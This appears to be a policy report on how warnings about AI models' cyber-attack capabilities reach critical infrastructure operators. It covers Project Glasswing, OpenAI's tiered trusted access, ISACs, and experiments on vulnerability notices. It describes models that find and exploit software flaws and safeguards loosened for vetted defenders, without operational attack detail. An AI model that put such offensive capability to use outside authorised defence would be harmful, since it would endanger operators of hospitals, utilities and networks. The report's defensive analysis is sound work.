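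All these channels are voluntary. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 and MPs first debated in January 2026, would add a duty to report serious incidents. As introduced, it would extend existing rules for essential services to data centres and larger IT contractors. The organisations it covers would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Including contractors matters for small operators because many of them leave their security to an outside firm.

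The bill would help the NCSC learn about attacks sooner, but it doesn't require an AI company to disclose a dangerous capability. It could also make operators more cautious, since they would send the same report to an adviser and to a regulator that can fine them.

### Testing by consent

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so the British channel works only while companies cooperate. Its December findings covered three models, all from OpenAI, so a bank couldn't tell from them how the newest models from Anthropic or Google would perform against the same network. AISI said it expected to test other companies' models later. It also needs a developer's help to switch off safeguards. Without that help, testers would mostly learn what a customer who follows the rules can do.

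The UK government has acted as though it needs to persuade the companies. A week after the April letter, it announced that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would ask leading AI companies to help it build defences for the country's most critical networks. An official who is asking companies for help would find it hard to publish a test result that embarrasses them.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that companies have their own reasons to agree, because they get skilled testers for free and a government result makes their claims more believable. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, and AISI's result supported that judgement. The American framework of August 2026 is voluntary too, and AISI can test open-weight models without permission the day they appear.

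This explains why companies have consented so far. It doesn't help much with a company that expects a bad result or would lose weeks of sales by waiting for the test. AISI could publish a list of the companies that refuse, but some of them might then stop cooperating altogether.

### Advice that fits everyone

The NCSC's critics can point out that the models took over Zero Energy even though it already followed many of the practices the NCSC recommends. The NCSC replies that most real networks are in worse shape. In November it said that even state-linked hackers often got in through internet-facing systems that lacked available security updates. Martin's September report adds that when AI models reached real systems during tests over the summer, most used basic methods, such as using exposed login details.

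That is a good answer for the average company, but it is less help to a bank or grid operator that has already done the basics. For such an organisation, the main lesson of Zero Energy is that it needs people watching the network at night. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that infrastructure organisations need to invest much more and use the help available. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) covered a survey in which MPs warned that Britain was unprepared, after a House of Lords committee had criticised the government's own preparations.

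The government plans to give more specific advice by searching for flaws itself. Project DROMOS, a trial of advanced AI on government systems, began as a four-week pilot and then moved to live networks, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. The NCSC now has £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which would look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. If the centre works, a hospital could receive a notice about its own equipment instead of general advice, though its staff would still have to fix the problem.

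### Distrust of GCHQ

GCHQ breaks into other people's networks, and some of its targets have been infrastructure operators. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, Belgium's main telecommunications company. A foreign operator that reads the NCSC's advice is getting it from an arm of the agency that hacked Belgacom. GCHQ also has to choose whether to disclose a software flaw or use it, although the NCSC has a leading part in those decisions.

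The NCSC's own staff have sometimes argued for more surveillance. In 2018 its technical director, Ian Levy, and a GCHQ colleague suggested that messaging companies could secretly add a government listener to an encrypted conversation. Apple, Google, Microsoft, WhatsApp and others signed a letter opposing the idea. The proposal came from the NCSC's most senior technical expert, which counts against the view that the NCSC is independent of its parent, GCHQ.

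Supporters answer that a public warning requires little trust. Anyone can check whether an update closes a flaw, AISI publishes its test results separately, and advice to turn on multi-factor authentication gives GCHQ no obvious way to spy on a company. This argument is convincing for warnings like the one on 1 December.

This view is less convincing for Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks. The first phase has £60 million in funding. Security companies and open-source developers would build the agents, which would run inside organisations across the country, while the NCSC would supply the platform and the threat intelligence. A company that joined would be letting software connected to part of an intelligence service watch its network. British-owned companies may readily accept that, but EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations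 and belongs to the French state, might want to know much more about what the platform sends back.

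## The view that companies and industry sectors should deal directly

Some AI developers and infrastructure owners want companies to normally warn each other directly. Developers would tell software makers and operators what a new model can do, and industry bodies such as ISACs would spread the news. Government agencies would be one recipient among many. A French-owned power company that won't connect to a GCHQ platform can still take a warning from an AI developer or from other power companies.

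AI companies tried a version of this direct approach on 27 August 2026, when the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter without needing an agency's permission. The letter warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported that it had more than 100 signatories, who thought hospitals as well as technology firms were at risk.

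### The case for it

A developer knows its own model better than any outsider does, because its staff have watched the model improve during training and can run it with the safeguards off. They can also give defenders the model itself. A software maker that has the model can immediately search its own code for flaws, while one that is only told AI can now find flaws in products like its own has to guess what that means.

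Operators also tend to believe people who do the same job. A bank's security chief knows that another bank runs similar software, answers to the same regulators and has no reason to exaggerate. Ben Flatgard, who leads cybersecurity policy at JPMorgan Chase, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies manage most American infrastructure and "can't outsource that responsibility".

The events of 2026 are supporters' best evidence that a government step adds delay and politics. CISA got Mythos about two months after JPMorgan did. In June the administration's order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and officials did not relax it for weeks, according to The Record. Defenders who had just received Mythos 5 lost it in the meantime. But companies can bring politics into the process too, since the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose cloud business was one of Anthropic's partners.

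Few supporters want to exclude the government entirely. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for the work.

### How Project Glasswing chose its partners

Anthropic named 11 launch partners in April. Nine were technology companies, and the other two were JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. None was a hospital, power company or water utility. More than 40 other organisations got access because they built or maintained critical software.

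Anthropic chose the organizations whose code mattered most. If Cisco fixes a flaw in a router, every hospital and utility that owns the router can install the fix, even if its staff have never heard of Mythos.

Partners took on few duties to anyone else. Anthropic expected them to share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able". It promised to publish its own report within 90 days and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Nobody had to tell outside operators anything, although a partner that found a flaw in another company's product would normally report it to that company.

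The first results came on 22 May. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated as serious. They found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

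Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected more patches soon, since it was early in the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw, but it admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. An operator is no safer after a partner finds a flaw if nobody fixes it, and may be less safe if word of the flaw gets out.

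For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for partners whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Hardly any local utility could reach that scale. New York City's water system, the largest in the United States, supplies fewer than ten million people. Many of the new partners were vendors, which sell or maintain software that other organisations use.

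ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that Anthropic did not name the partners or the more than 15 countries involved. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had got access. To find out whether the maker of a plant's control software takes part, a water manager has to ask the maker.

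In August Anthropic began offering the output of Claude Mythos 5 more widely than access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, while a user who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less to misuse. Security companies could therefore put Mythos 5 inside products that their customers already used. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams apply, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers.

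### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started by having defenders apply for access. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, it checks who they are and what their work is for, then loosens the model's safeguards to match. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how the same model family responds at each.

With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack that exploits a published flaw, though it may offer safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For approved defenders, it writes a working demonstration of the attack, which helps them confirm that a patch has worked, but it won't run the attack against a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that for people with authority to test the machine, so OpenAI gives it to a smaller group and monitors them more closely. In May, OpenAI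 opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

| | Project Glasswing at launch | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Mainly organisations that Anthropic selects because many others depend on their software | Defenders who apply and pass OpenAI's checks |
| What they get | Mythos Preview, which the public can't use | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, or the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber |
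| Main conditions | Use for defence, and some sharing of lessons among partners | Authorised defensive work, and logins that resist phishing |

OpenAI said the Cyber version was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable, but a source told Axios that it was roughly level with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). If that is right, the choice between the two programmes is mostly about how many people to trust. OpenAI criticised restricting such models to "a very small group of approved partners" (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's October tiers suggest that it partly adopted this view, though by then it also had better safeguards and more competitors.

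Letting organisations apply is fairer than making them wait for an invitation, because a mid-sized hospital group can at least try. But an organisation still needs a security team to apply, and another organisation's security team can't do much with a network it has never seen.

### From a member's report to an alert

ISACs pass on warnings that companies don't deliver themselves. Suppose a bank's staff find a malicious attachment in an email. An analyst enters the sender's address, the file's digital fingerprint and a description in the ISAC's online portal, adds a Traffic Light Protocol label, and chooses whether to let other members see the bank's name. ISAC staff remove anything that would identify the bank, such as computer names. They compare the report with others, add advice and send an alert to members.

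Some members feed the technical details straight into their firewalls. Others search old email for the same attachment and report what they find, and the ISAC updates the alert. Within hours, hundreds of banks may be able to block an attack that only one of them has seen. The victim has to trust the ISAC to hide its name, and the other members have to trust that the report is real.

News of a new AI model comes from outside the sector, so there is no victim to protect and often nothing to add to a firewall. The ISAC can only explain what the news means for its sector. That depends heavily on staff who know both AI and the sector's equipment, and some ISACs can afford far more than others.

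### Four sectors compared

These figures are approximate and describe the mid-2020s.

| Sector | Who pays | Members | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FS-ISAC) | Members, with dues that rise with a firm's size | Several thousand firms in more than 70 countries | Tens of millions of dollars a year, and more than 100 staff |
| Electricity (E-ISAC) | Mostly electricity customers, through fees that the industry's reliability body collects from utilities | More than 1,500 organisations, mainly in the United States and Canada | Tens of millions of dollars a year, and several dozen staff |
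| Health (Health-ISAC) | Members, with dues that rise with revenue | Roughly 1,000 hospitals, insurers, drug companies and device makers | Several million dollars a year or more, and a few dozen staff |
| Water (WaterISAC) | Members, with dues that rise with the population served | Around 400 utilities, many of them large | A few million dollars a year at most, and a very small staff |

The 400 or so member utilities make up less than 1% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems. They supply a large share of the population, but almost no small systems are members. The electricity centre has the steadiest income, because a utility can't save money by staying out. It also runs a monitoring programme that draws on classified intelligence.

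WaterISAC was the quickest of the three centres whose warnings are public. On 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos, it told members that the model would speed up existing threats but had not created a new kind of attack. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) relayed press reports of a notable risk to sectors with old industrial equipment, such as water. For practical steps, it referred readers to a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for chief information security officers, a post that most water systems don't have.

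In *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026), posted on 11 June, WaterISAC told utilities that the release was not an emergency in itself but advised members to expect less time between the publication of a flaw and its use in an attack. The advice was sensible and calm, but within about a day the government's order had led Anthropic to withdraw the model. WaterISAC joined Gold Eagle the next month and promised, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), to pass on whatever was useful to members.

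FS-ISAC, the finance centre, gave more detailed advice on 19 April in its *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), which made nine recommendations and explained the reason for each. It advised banks to assume that someone is about to exploit every known flaw, cut the time they allow for fixing serious flaws from weeks to days, keep software no more than two major versions out of date, and join vendors' programmes that give customers early access to fixes.

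The finance centre later revised this advice using lessons from member institutions that had access to frontier models. It changed the deadline for fixes to "hours or days" and tightened the limit on old software to one version behind. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* also asked members to report what they learned about models' capabilities and about attackers' use of them. This is the best evidence for dealing directly, because the ISAC gathered lessons from banks that had used the models and published them for everyone, including banks without access.

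Health-ISAC published its bulletin, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), on 12 May, five weeks after the launch, after working with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics on the research. The bulletin forecast that similar tools would spread worldwide by late 2026 and let people without expertise carry out complex attacks. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, its chief executive, Denise Anderson, urged security teams to patch faster and plan how to take devices offline to do it. Hospitals have to keep wards running while those devices are out of use. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, feared simultaneous outages at many hospitals in one region, which would leave ambulances with nowhere nearby to go, according to Health-ISAC's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*.

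The electricity centre shares most of its analysis through a portal for members, so outsiders can't easily judge its advice about Mythos.

ISACs also use each other's work. In September 2025, Health-ISAC sent its members seven papers on AI from the financial sector's ISAC, on subjects from vendor risk to acceptable use (Health-ISAC, 2025). This gives other sectors the work of the richest ISAC at little cost, but papers written for banks don't cover medical devices such as infusion pumps.

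### What happened to the federal part

Federal money kept the Multi-State ISAC mostly free for about two decades, and more than 18,000 state and local organisations had joined. The Trump administration cut about $10 million from its funding in March 2025 and ended the remaining federal agreement that September. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs it, then began charging for membership. Towns now have to pay or leave, unless their state pays for them, as California does.

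A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI filled part of the gap by starting a pilot with the Center for Internet Security in which state and local governments use its models to find weaknesses and decide what to fix first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) also reports that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff. Glasswing's selection missed these organisations. They would also depend on a supplier that could change its prices or end the pilot.

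In July 2025, at about the time the government was withdrawing from this ISAC, the White House's AI Action Plan asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up an ISAC for AI with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert operators.

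In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA said the plan for an AI information-sharing centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no timetable. He told Nextgov/FCW that officials didn't want to duplicate what private groups were already doing (*AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). There is no public sign that the centre had opened by December, so it played no part in the warnings about Mythos or its successors.

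Industry has gone ahead with its own arrangements for sharing threat information. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Nvidia, planned its own Shared AI Findings Exchange, the kind of parallel body Andersen had wanted to avoid. Eight telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, had already formed a new ISAC in May, citing the speed of AI-driven threats as one reason. It builds on an older centre that government and industry had shared since 1984, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). The new ISAC's first director previously held senior posts at CISA and the FBI.

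### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

The most ambitious private body, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, started before Mythos appeared. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AIG, AT&T, Lumen, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy founded it in February 2026. It grew out of a working group that had brought together finance, energy and telecommunications for over a decade, which the founders made a nonprofit so that it could recruit more members.

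They wanted to plan across sectors. A bank can't open without electricity and phone lines, and each sector's emergency plan tends to assume that the others are still working. The alliance will map those dependencies and write a procedure for a national emergency that hits several sectors at once, including who decides which service to restore first. It also plans to support government action against hostile hackers and to advise on legislation. The alliance is meant for problems like an AI-driven attack on a supplier that banks and power companies share, although its published plan is about crises in general.

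Federal cutbacks were a large part of the motive. Michele Guido, the alliance's executive director, pointed to the changes at CISA and the end of CIPAC, the framework that let sectors meet officials in private. The alliance still works with CISA on incident response plans, and Flatgard said it needed the government's help to succeed.

Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, thinks a private group may move faster, but warns that it lacks the government's intelligence and immunity from antitrust law. Competitors that privately agree on how to treat a supplier could be sued. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the 2015 sharing act protects some cooperation on cybersecurity from antitrust claims. By November, however, the act was close to expiring. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the charter of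 CIPAC's replacement leaves out the legal protections participants used to have, so even companies that deal directly with each other depend on Congress for legal protection.

The alliance's leaders want members with money and staff to put into projects. They plan to consult small utilities but may not admit them. Weiss warned that bypassing the ISACs would confuse operators.

### Why members hold back

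Sharing has an economic problem that goodwill alone doesn't solve. Suppose an ISAC has 21 members and one of them has just caught an intruder. If it reported the case, it would lose 10 in staff time and legal risk and gain nothing, because it already knows what happened. Each of the 20 others would gain 2 from reading the report. The group would be better off by 20 × 2 − 10 = 30, but the only member that can produce the report would lose 10, so it doesn't report the case.

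If every member faces the same choice once and all of them report, each gives up 10 and reads 20 reports worth 2 apiece, for a net gain of 30. A member that reads the others' reports but doesn't report gains 40. Whatever the others do, a member is 10 better off not reporting, and if they all reason this way, nobody reports and nobody gains anything.

Anonymity and legal protection might cut the reporter's loss from 10 to 3, but the reporter would still gain nothing, so it needs something in return. If each reader paid 1 per report, the reporter would come out 10 ahead and each reader would still be 1 ahead. An ISAC can also threaten to cut off members that never contribute. A member would lose 40 by being cut off and save only 10 by not reporting, so the threat ought to work, except that the ISAC can't tell a member hiding a break-in from one that hasn't had one.

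Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) made the general argument in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, soon after the first ISACs appeared. In their model, sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money, so every firm gains if all take part. Without some incentive, though, each firm tries to free-ride on the others' spending and sharing, and the industry spends too little on security.

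In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) modelled competing firms that choose their prices, their security spending and how much security information to share. The gains from sharing were larger for bigger firms and in industries where customers can easily switch between suppliers. They also found that sharing and security spending rise together, whereas in the earlier model a firm that receives information spends less on security.

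The second model fits the four sectors fairly well. Banks are large and compete hard, and they have the biggest ISAC. A water utility is usually a small local monopoly whose customers can't leave after a break-in. But there are also simpler explanations for the pattern, since banks have far more money and their regulators expect them to take part.

When an AI developer reports a dangerous capability it has found, most of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies invest too little in preparing a joint response to failures because the benefits are widespread while the costs are concentrated. He proposes that developers and others commit in advance to what they will do if certain signs appear, and share those plans with each other. Companies still warned the public in 2026, partly because a warning can be good for business.

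### Who chooses and who profits

Critics object that private companies are deciding who gets protection. ProMarket found it unclear how Anthropic had decided at the launch which companies ran critical infrastructure, and noted that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing. Health systems also asked to be included, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Supporters can reply that somebody has to choose while a model is too dangerous for general use, and that the June executive order gave no criteria for the government's trusted partners either. That is true, but Congress can summon an official to answer questions about the government's list, whereas a company can decline to publish its own, as Anthropic did in June.

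The charge that AI companies warn of dangers while selling their products is harder to dismiss. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. By August, Anthropic was also selling scans with Mythos 5 to its business customers. ProMarket recalled that OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and the predicted harm never came.

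The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker now that outsiders have tested the newer claims. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated attacks that AISI used at the time. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after using Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Profit also solves part of the economic problem, because a company that earns money from defence has a reason to warn people. But it may describe the danger in a way that makes its own product look like the answer, and it earns very little from recommending free fixes, such as taking an old login page off the internet.

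The programmes also started with large firms. Two weeks after the launch, Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, argued in *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready* (2026) that the biggest companies can update their systems, while smaller businesses and the local agencies that run water and power often can't. She wanted public and private investment directed to those businesses and agencies. But opening the programmes to thousands of small organisations would give more people a chance to leak the models or their findings.

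Anthropic replies that small operators don't need the model. It expects hospitals and utilities to benefit fastest through the security products they already use, with Mythos running in the background. This is a good answer for a hospital that pays a security company to watch its network, but it does much less for a water department that has no such contract and a pump controller whose manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago.

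## Do warnings change what operators do?

The four views disagree about who should deliver warnings, but all assume that receiving one makes an operator safer. Nobody appears to have tested this for capability warnings. The closest evidence comes from experiments on vulnerability notices, most of them done before AI models could find flaws in large numbers. Researchers scanned the internet for systems with a particular weakness, told some of the people responsible, and scanned again to see who had fixed it. They compared the results with those of a control group that got no notice.

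### The Heartbleed emails

The first large test followed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use for encryption. The flaw let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords. Its disclosure in April 2014 made headlines around the world, and nearly all the most popular websites fixed it within a day. Potential attackers were scanning for it within 22 hours. Progress then stalled, and two weeks after the disclosure, 2.4% of the web servers that offered encrypted connections were still vulnerable.

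Zakir Durumeric and other university researchers looked up a contact address for each network that still had vulnerable machines. They split the 4,648 contacts at random, emailing half on 28 April and the rest on 7 May. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines, explained the flaw and linked to a guide to fixing it.

A day after the first emails, 20.6% of the contacts who had received one had fixed at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of those who had not yet been emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the email had got about one extra contact in eight to act, at almost no cost. The second group caught up once its emails arrived, and both groups levelled off at about 57%.

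All seventeen recipients who filled in a survey had already known about Heartbleed and done some work on it. They usually explained that they didn't control the servers in question or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is small, and these were among the friendliest recipients. But if they were typical, operators already knew about the danger. The useful part of the email was then the list of machines that still had the flaw, which operators couldn't get from weeks of news coverage.

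The researchers didn't email the owners of embedded devices, which are small computers built into other equipment, because many of these devices probably had no fix that an administrator could install. Embedded devices made up more than half of the vulnerable machines the researchers found, and were the machines most like a utility's equipment.

### Messengers and wording

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested warnings about equipment closer to critical infrastructure. They found about 46,000 industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, most of them without a password. Of the 2,563 contacts for these systems, they sent no notice to 657, wrote directly to 1,239 and asked official computer emergency response teams to notify the rest. They sent some of these requests to the national team in the contact's country and others to US-CERT,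 the American government's team, whose work CISA later took over.

After two days, 6.8% of the contacts who had received a detailed email directly had fixed something, compared with 1.7% of those reached through national teams and 1.0% of those reached through US-CERT. The US-CERT result was statistically no better than sending nothing. The researchers suspected that US-CERT hadn't forwarded the notices, and one national team told them it had received none.

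This result weakens the case for a government hub. But US-CERT was handling an unsolicited list from academics, and CISA has more reason to follow up on notices that come from its own scans.

The researchers also varied the wording. After two days, a long email explaining the problem and the remedy had done about 55% better than a short one, but the gap later narrowed and could have been chance. Emails translated into the recipient's language did worse, possibly because people didn't expect an American university to write to them in German and suspected a scam. About 17% of recipients followed a link to further advice when the email contained one, and at most 40% of those visitors fixed anything. A second email a month later made no difference to people who had ignored the first.

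Even the best version of the notice led no more than 18% of contacts to act within two weeks, and most of those left some of their systems exposed. The increase in action lasted only a few days. Notices had no measurable effect on another problem in the experiment, servers that attackers use to flood other people's networks with traffic. The owners of these servers had received many such notices over the years.

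At about the same time, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, sent warnings about vulnerable websites. Nearly all of the 44,790 sites ran an outdated version of WordPress, a popular publishing system, with a flaw that already had a fix. The other 925 were popular sites with individual flaws that their owners probably didn't know about. The researchers sent no warnings about a fifth of the sites and used a different route for each of the other fifths: standard addresses such as "webmaster", the owner's registered address, the company hosting the site, and response teams and other coordinators.

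| Weakness | Fixed with a notice | Fixed without one | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 39.5% of contacts | 26.8% | 8 days |
| Exposed control systems and firewall errors, best email | At most 18% of contacts | About 11 percentage points fewer | 2 weeks |
| Outdated WordPress | 25.8% of sites | 23.3% | About a month |
| Unknown flaws in popular sites | 12.6% of sites | 2.2% | About a month |

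In the first two rows, a recipient counted as having acted if it fixed at least one machine. The last two rows suggest that a notice adds more when the recipient had no other way to learn of the flaw. WordPress sites update routinely, so many owners fixed the flaw without knowing it was there.

Stock and colleagues also found that most of their notices failed before anyone read about the flaw. Only 5.8% of the detailed reports they prepared were ever opened, but when someone did open one, the site's owner fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.3%, close to the 2.5-point gap between the WordPress sites with and without notices.

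Sending warnings through intermediaries did not solve this problem. Of the 20 national response teams that the researchers contacted, 18 replied, but 10 of those never opened a report and probably never forwarded any. The five hosting companies with the most affected sites in the sample, 2,082 in total, opened none either. Much of the coordinators' success came from Ops-T, a closed community of security professionals who already trusted each other. The German response team was also more helpful than most, perhaps because it had dealt with the researchers' German university before.

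Warnings had the highest success rate when they went through a channel that people had joined in advance. Frank Li and others studied more than 760,000 cases in which Google detected that hackers had taken over a website. When Google could message an owner who had registered with its service for site managers, more than 75% of sites recovered. When the only signal was a warning label in search results, 43% did. This was not a randomised experiment, and owners who register are probably more attentive than others. Owners also had a strong incentive to fix their sites, because Google was turning their visitors away. Even so, the finding supports the case for services such as the NCSC's Early Warning, which organisations join before anything goes wrong.

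### From a flaw to a capability

These experiments suggest that a capability warning by itself will do little. Heartbleed had its own name and worldwide news coverage, yet people still didn't know which of their machines were vulnerable, so they will learn even less from an announcement that a new model is good at hacking. This is a good reason to turn capability warnings into vulnerability notices, as the 2024 proposal for a government coordinator recommended.

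But the comparison is imperfect. The researchers could count fixes because the fixes were visible from outside. Some of the best responses to a capability warning, such as hiring someone to watch the network at night or rehearsing a recovery, would not show up in a scan. People who acted on a notice also did so within days, while acting on a capability warning takes months of work and a larger budget. Warnings may change board decisions in ways that none of these methods would detect.

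The sender was different too. An engineer who ignores an email from an unknown university may read one from the NCSC or from an ISAC that the utility pays to belong to, so the experiments may understate the effect of official warnings. They may also overstate it, because they took place when such notices were fairly rare. A security manager in 2026 may receive several urgent notices a week, and the owners of the servers used for traffic floods had apparently stopped responding to theirs.

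Later research has mostly confirmed how hard it is to reach the right person. *Make notifications great again*, which tested notices about misconfigured servers that direct internet traffic, reports that reliable contact details were very difficult to collect in large numbers. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes the same difficulty, made worse by the growing number and variety of flaws.

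*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a later trial that tested pressure as well as information. It involved 1,688 of an internet provider's home customers, whose equipment attackers could misuse. The provider quarantined some of them, limiting their internet access until they fixed the problem or chose to release themselves. Of these, 87% fixed it, compared with 76% of customers who only got an email and more than half of those who got nothing. Many of the weaknesses disappeared by themselves, so the effect of quarantine was smaller than the 87% suggests. A government could hardly cut off a hospital to make it install an update, but a regulator's deadline also applies pressure.

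### Equipment with no address

Notices about industrial equipment often can't reach its operator. Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, counted roughly 134,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet in its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), about 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. A remote pump house may connect only through a mobile modem, and the public record for its internet address then names the phone company. A researcher who finds the controller can tell the phone company, but it has no authority over the pump, and the utility may never hear about the problem.

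On 30 July 2026 CISA warned that attackers were breaking into exposed controllers at water utilities, changing the passwords to lock staff out and altering network addresses to disconnect the equipment. Some communities had to boil their water, and some utilities ran their plants by hand for long periods. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency reported incidents in at least seven states. CISA added that a supplier or contractor may have installed a modem without recording it, so a utility could read the alert and mistakenly believe it had no such equipment.

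A warning can work well if it also goes to someone who knows the systems' owners. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* describes how the company found hundreds of water systems' control screens on the internet, 40 of which anyone with a browser could operate. All of them used the same software, so Censys told both the software's maker and the Environmental Protection Agency. Within nine days 24% of the systems were secure, and a few weeks later 58% were. By May 2025 fewer than 6% were still online without proper protection.

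There was no control group, but these rates are far higher than the 18% that the best emails achieved in 2016, probably because the maker knew its customers and could help them change the settings. This is a point in favour of companies dealing directly with each other, although a government agency was also involved.

### CISA's ransomware notices

CISA began a similar programme in January 2023, as a 2022 law required. It looks for internet-facing systems with flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use, and its regional staff contact the owners. Each notice gives the device's manufacturer and model, its internet address, how CISA found it and how to fix it, according to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023). The recipient can check with CISA whether the sender is genuine. Because the notice comes from a local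 official and is hard to mistake for a scam, it avoids two of the problems in the experiments.

*Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*, by CISA staff Radesky, Kennelley and Marquardt, reports that the agency sent 1,754 notices in 2023. When CISA scanned again, owners had patched the device, protected it in some other way or taken it offline in 852 cases (49%).

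That is better than most of the experiments achieved, but CISA had no control group, so it can't tell how many owners would have acted anyway. In the Heartbleed and WordPress control groups, about a quarter of owners acted without a notice. If the same was true here, about 440 of the 852 fixes would have happened without CISA, and the notices would account for the other 410 or so. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the share that acted without a notice ranged from 2% to more than half in the experiments.

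The notices also went mostly to government and health organisations. Government bodies, including schools, received 641 and health organisations received 440. Water utilities received ten, possibly because few of them had these particular flaws or because CISA couldn't tell which devices belonged to them.

None of these figures measures ransomware attacks. Fixing a device falls between a programme's outputs, such as notices sent, and its outcomes, such as attacks that fail, because it closes one way in but an attacker may find another. Radesky and colleagues also state that organisations in CISA's free scanning service typically cut their exposure by 40% within a year. They don't compare these organisations with similar ones outside the service, and an organisation that signs up has already decided to improve its security.

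Evidence from CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have already exploited has the same weakness. CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot updates* describes how the agency linked the list to its ransomware notices so that anyone could see which flaws ransomware gangs use. In 2023 CISA reported that federal agencies, which must fix listed flaws by a deadline, fixed them nine days faster on average than other flaws. The list probably doesn't account for all of that difference, since administrators would hurry to fix a flaw under attack anyway.

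CISA's list of flaws already used in attacks may still be the most useful thing it publishes for a small operator, because a utility that can install only five updates this month needs to know which five. AI models that find thousands of flaws make choosing the right updates more important, but they may also make past attacks a less reliable guide to the next one.

### The decline of automated sharing

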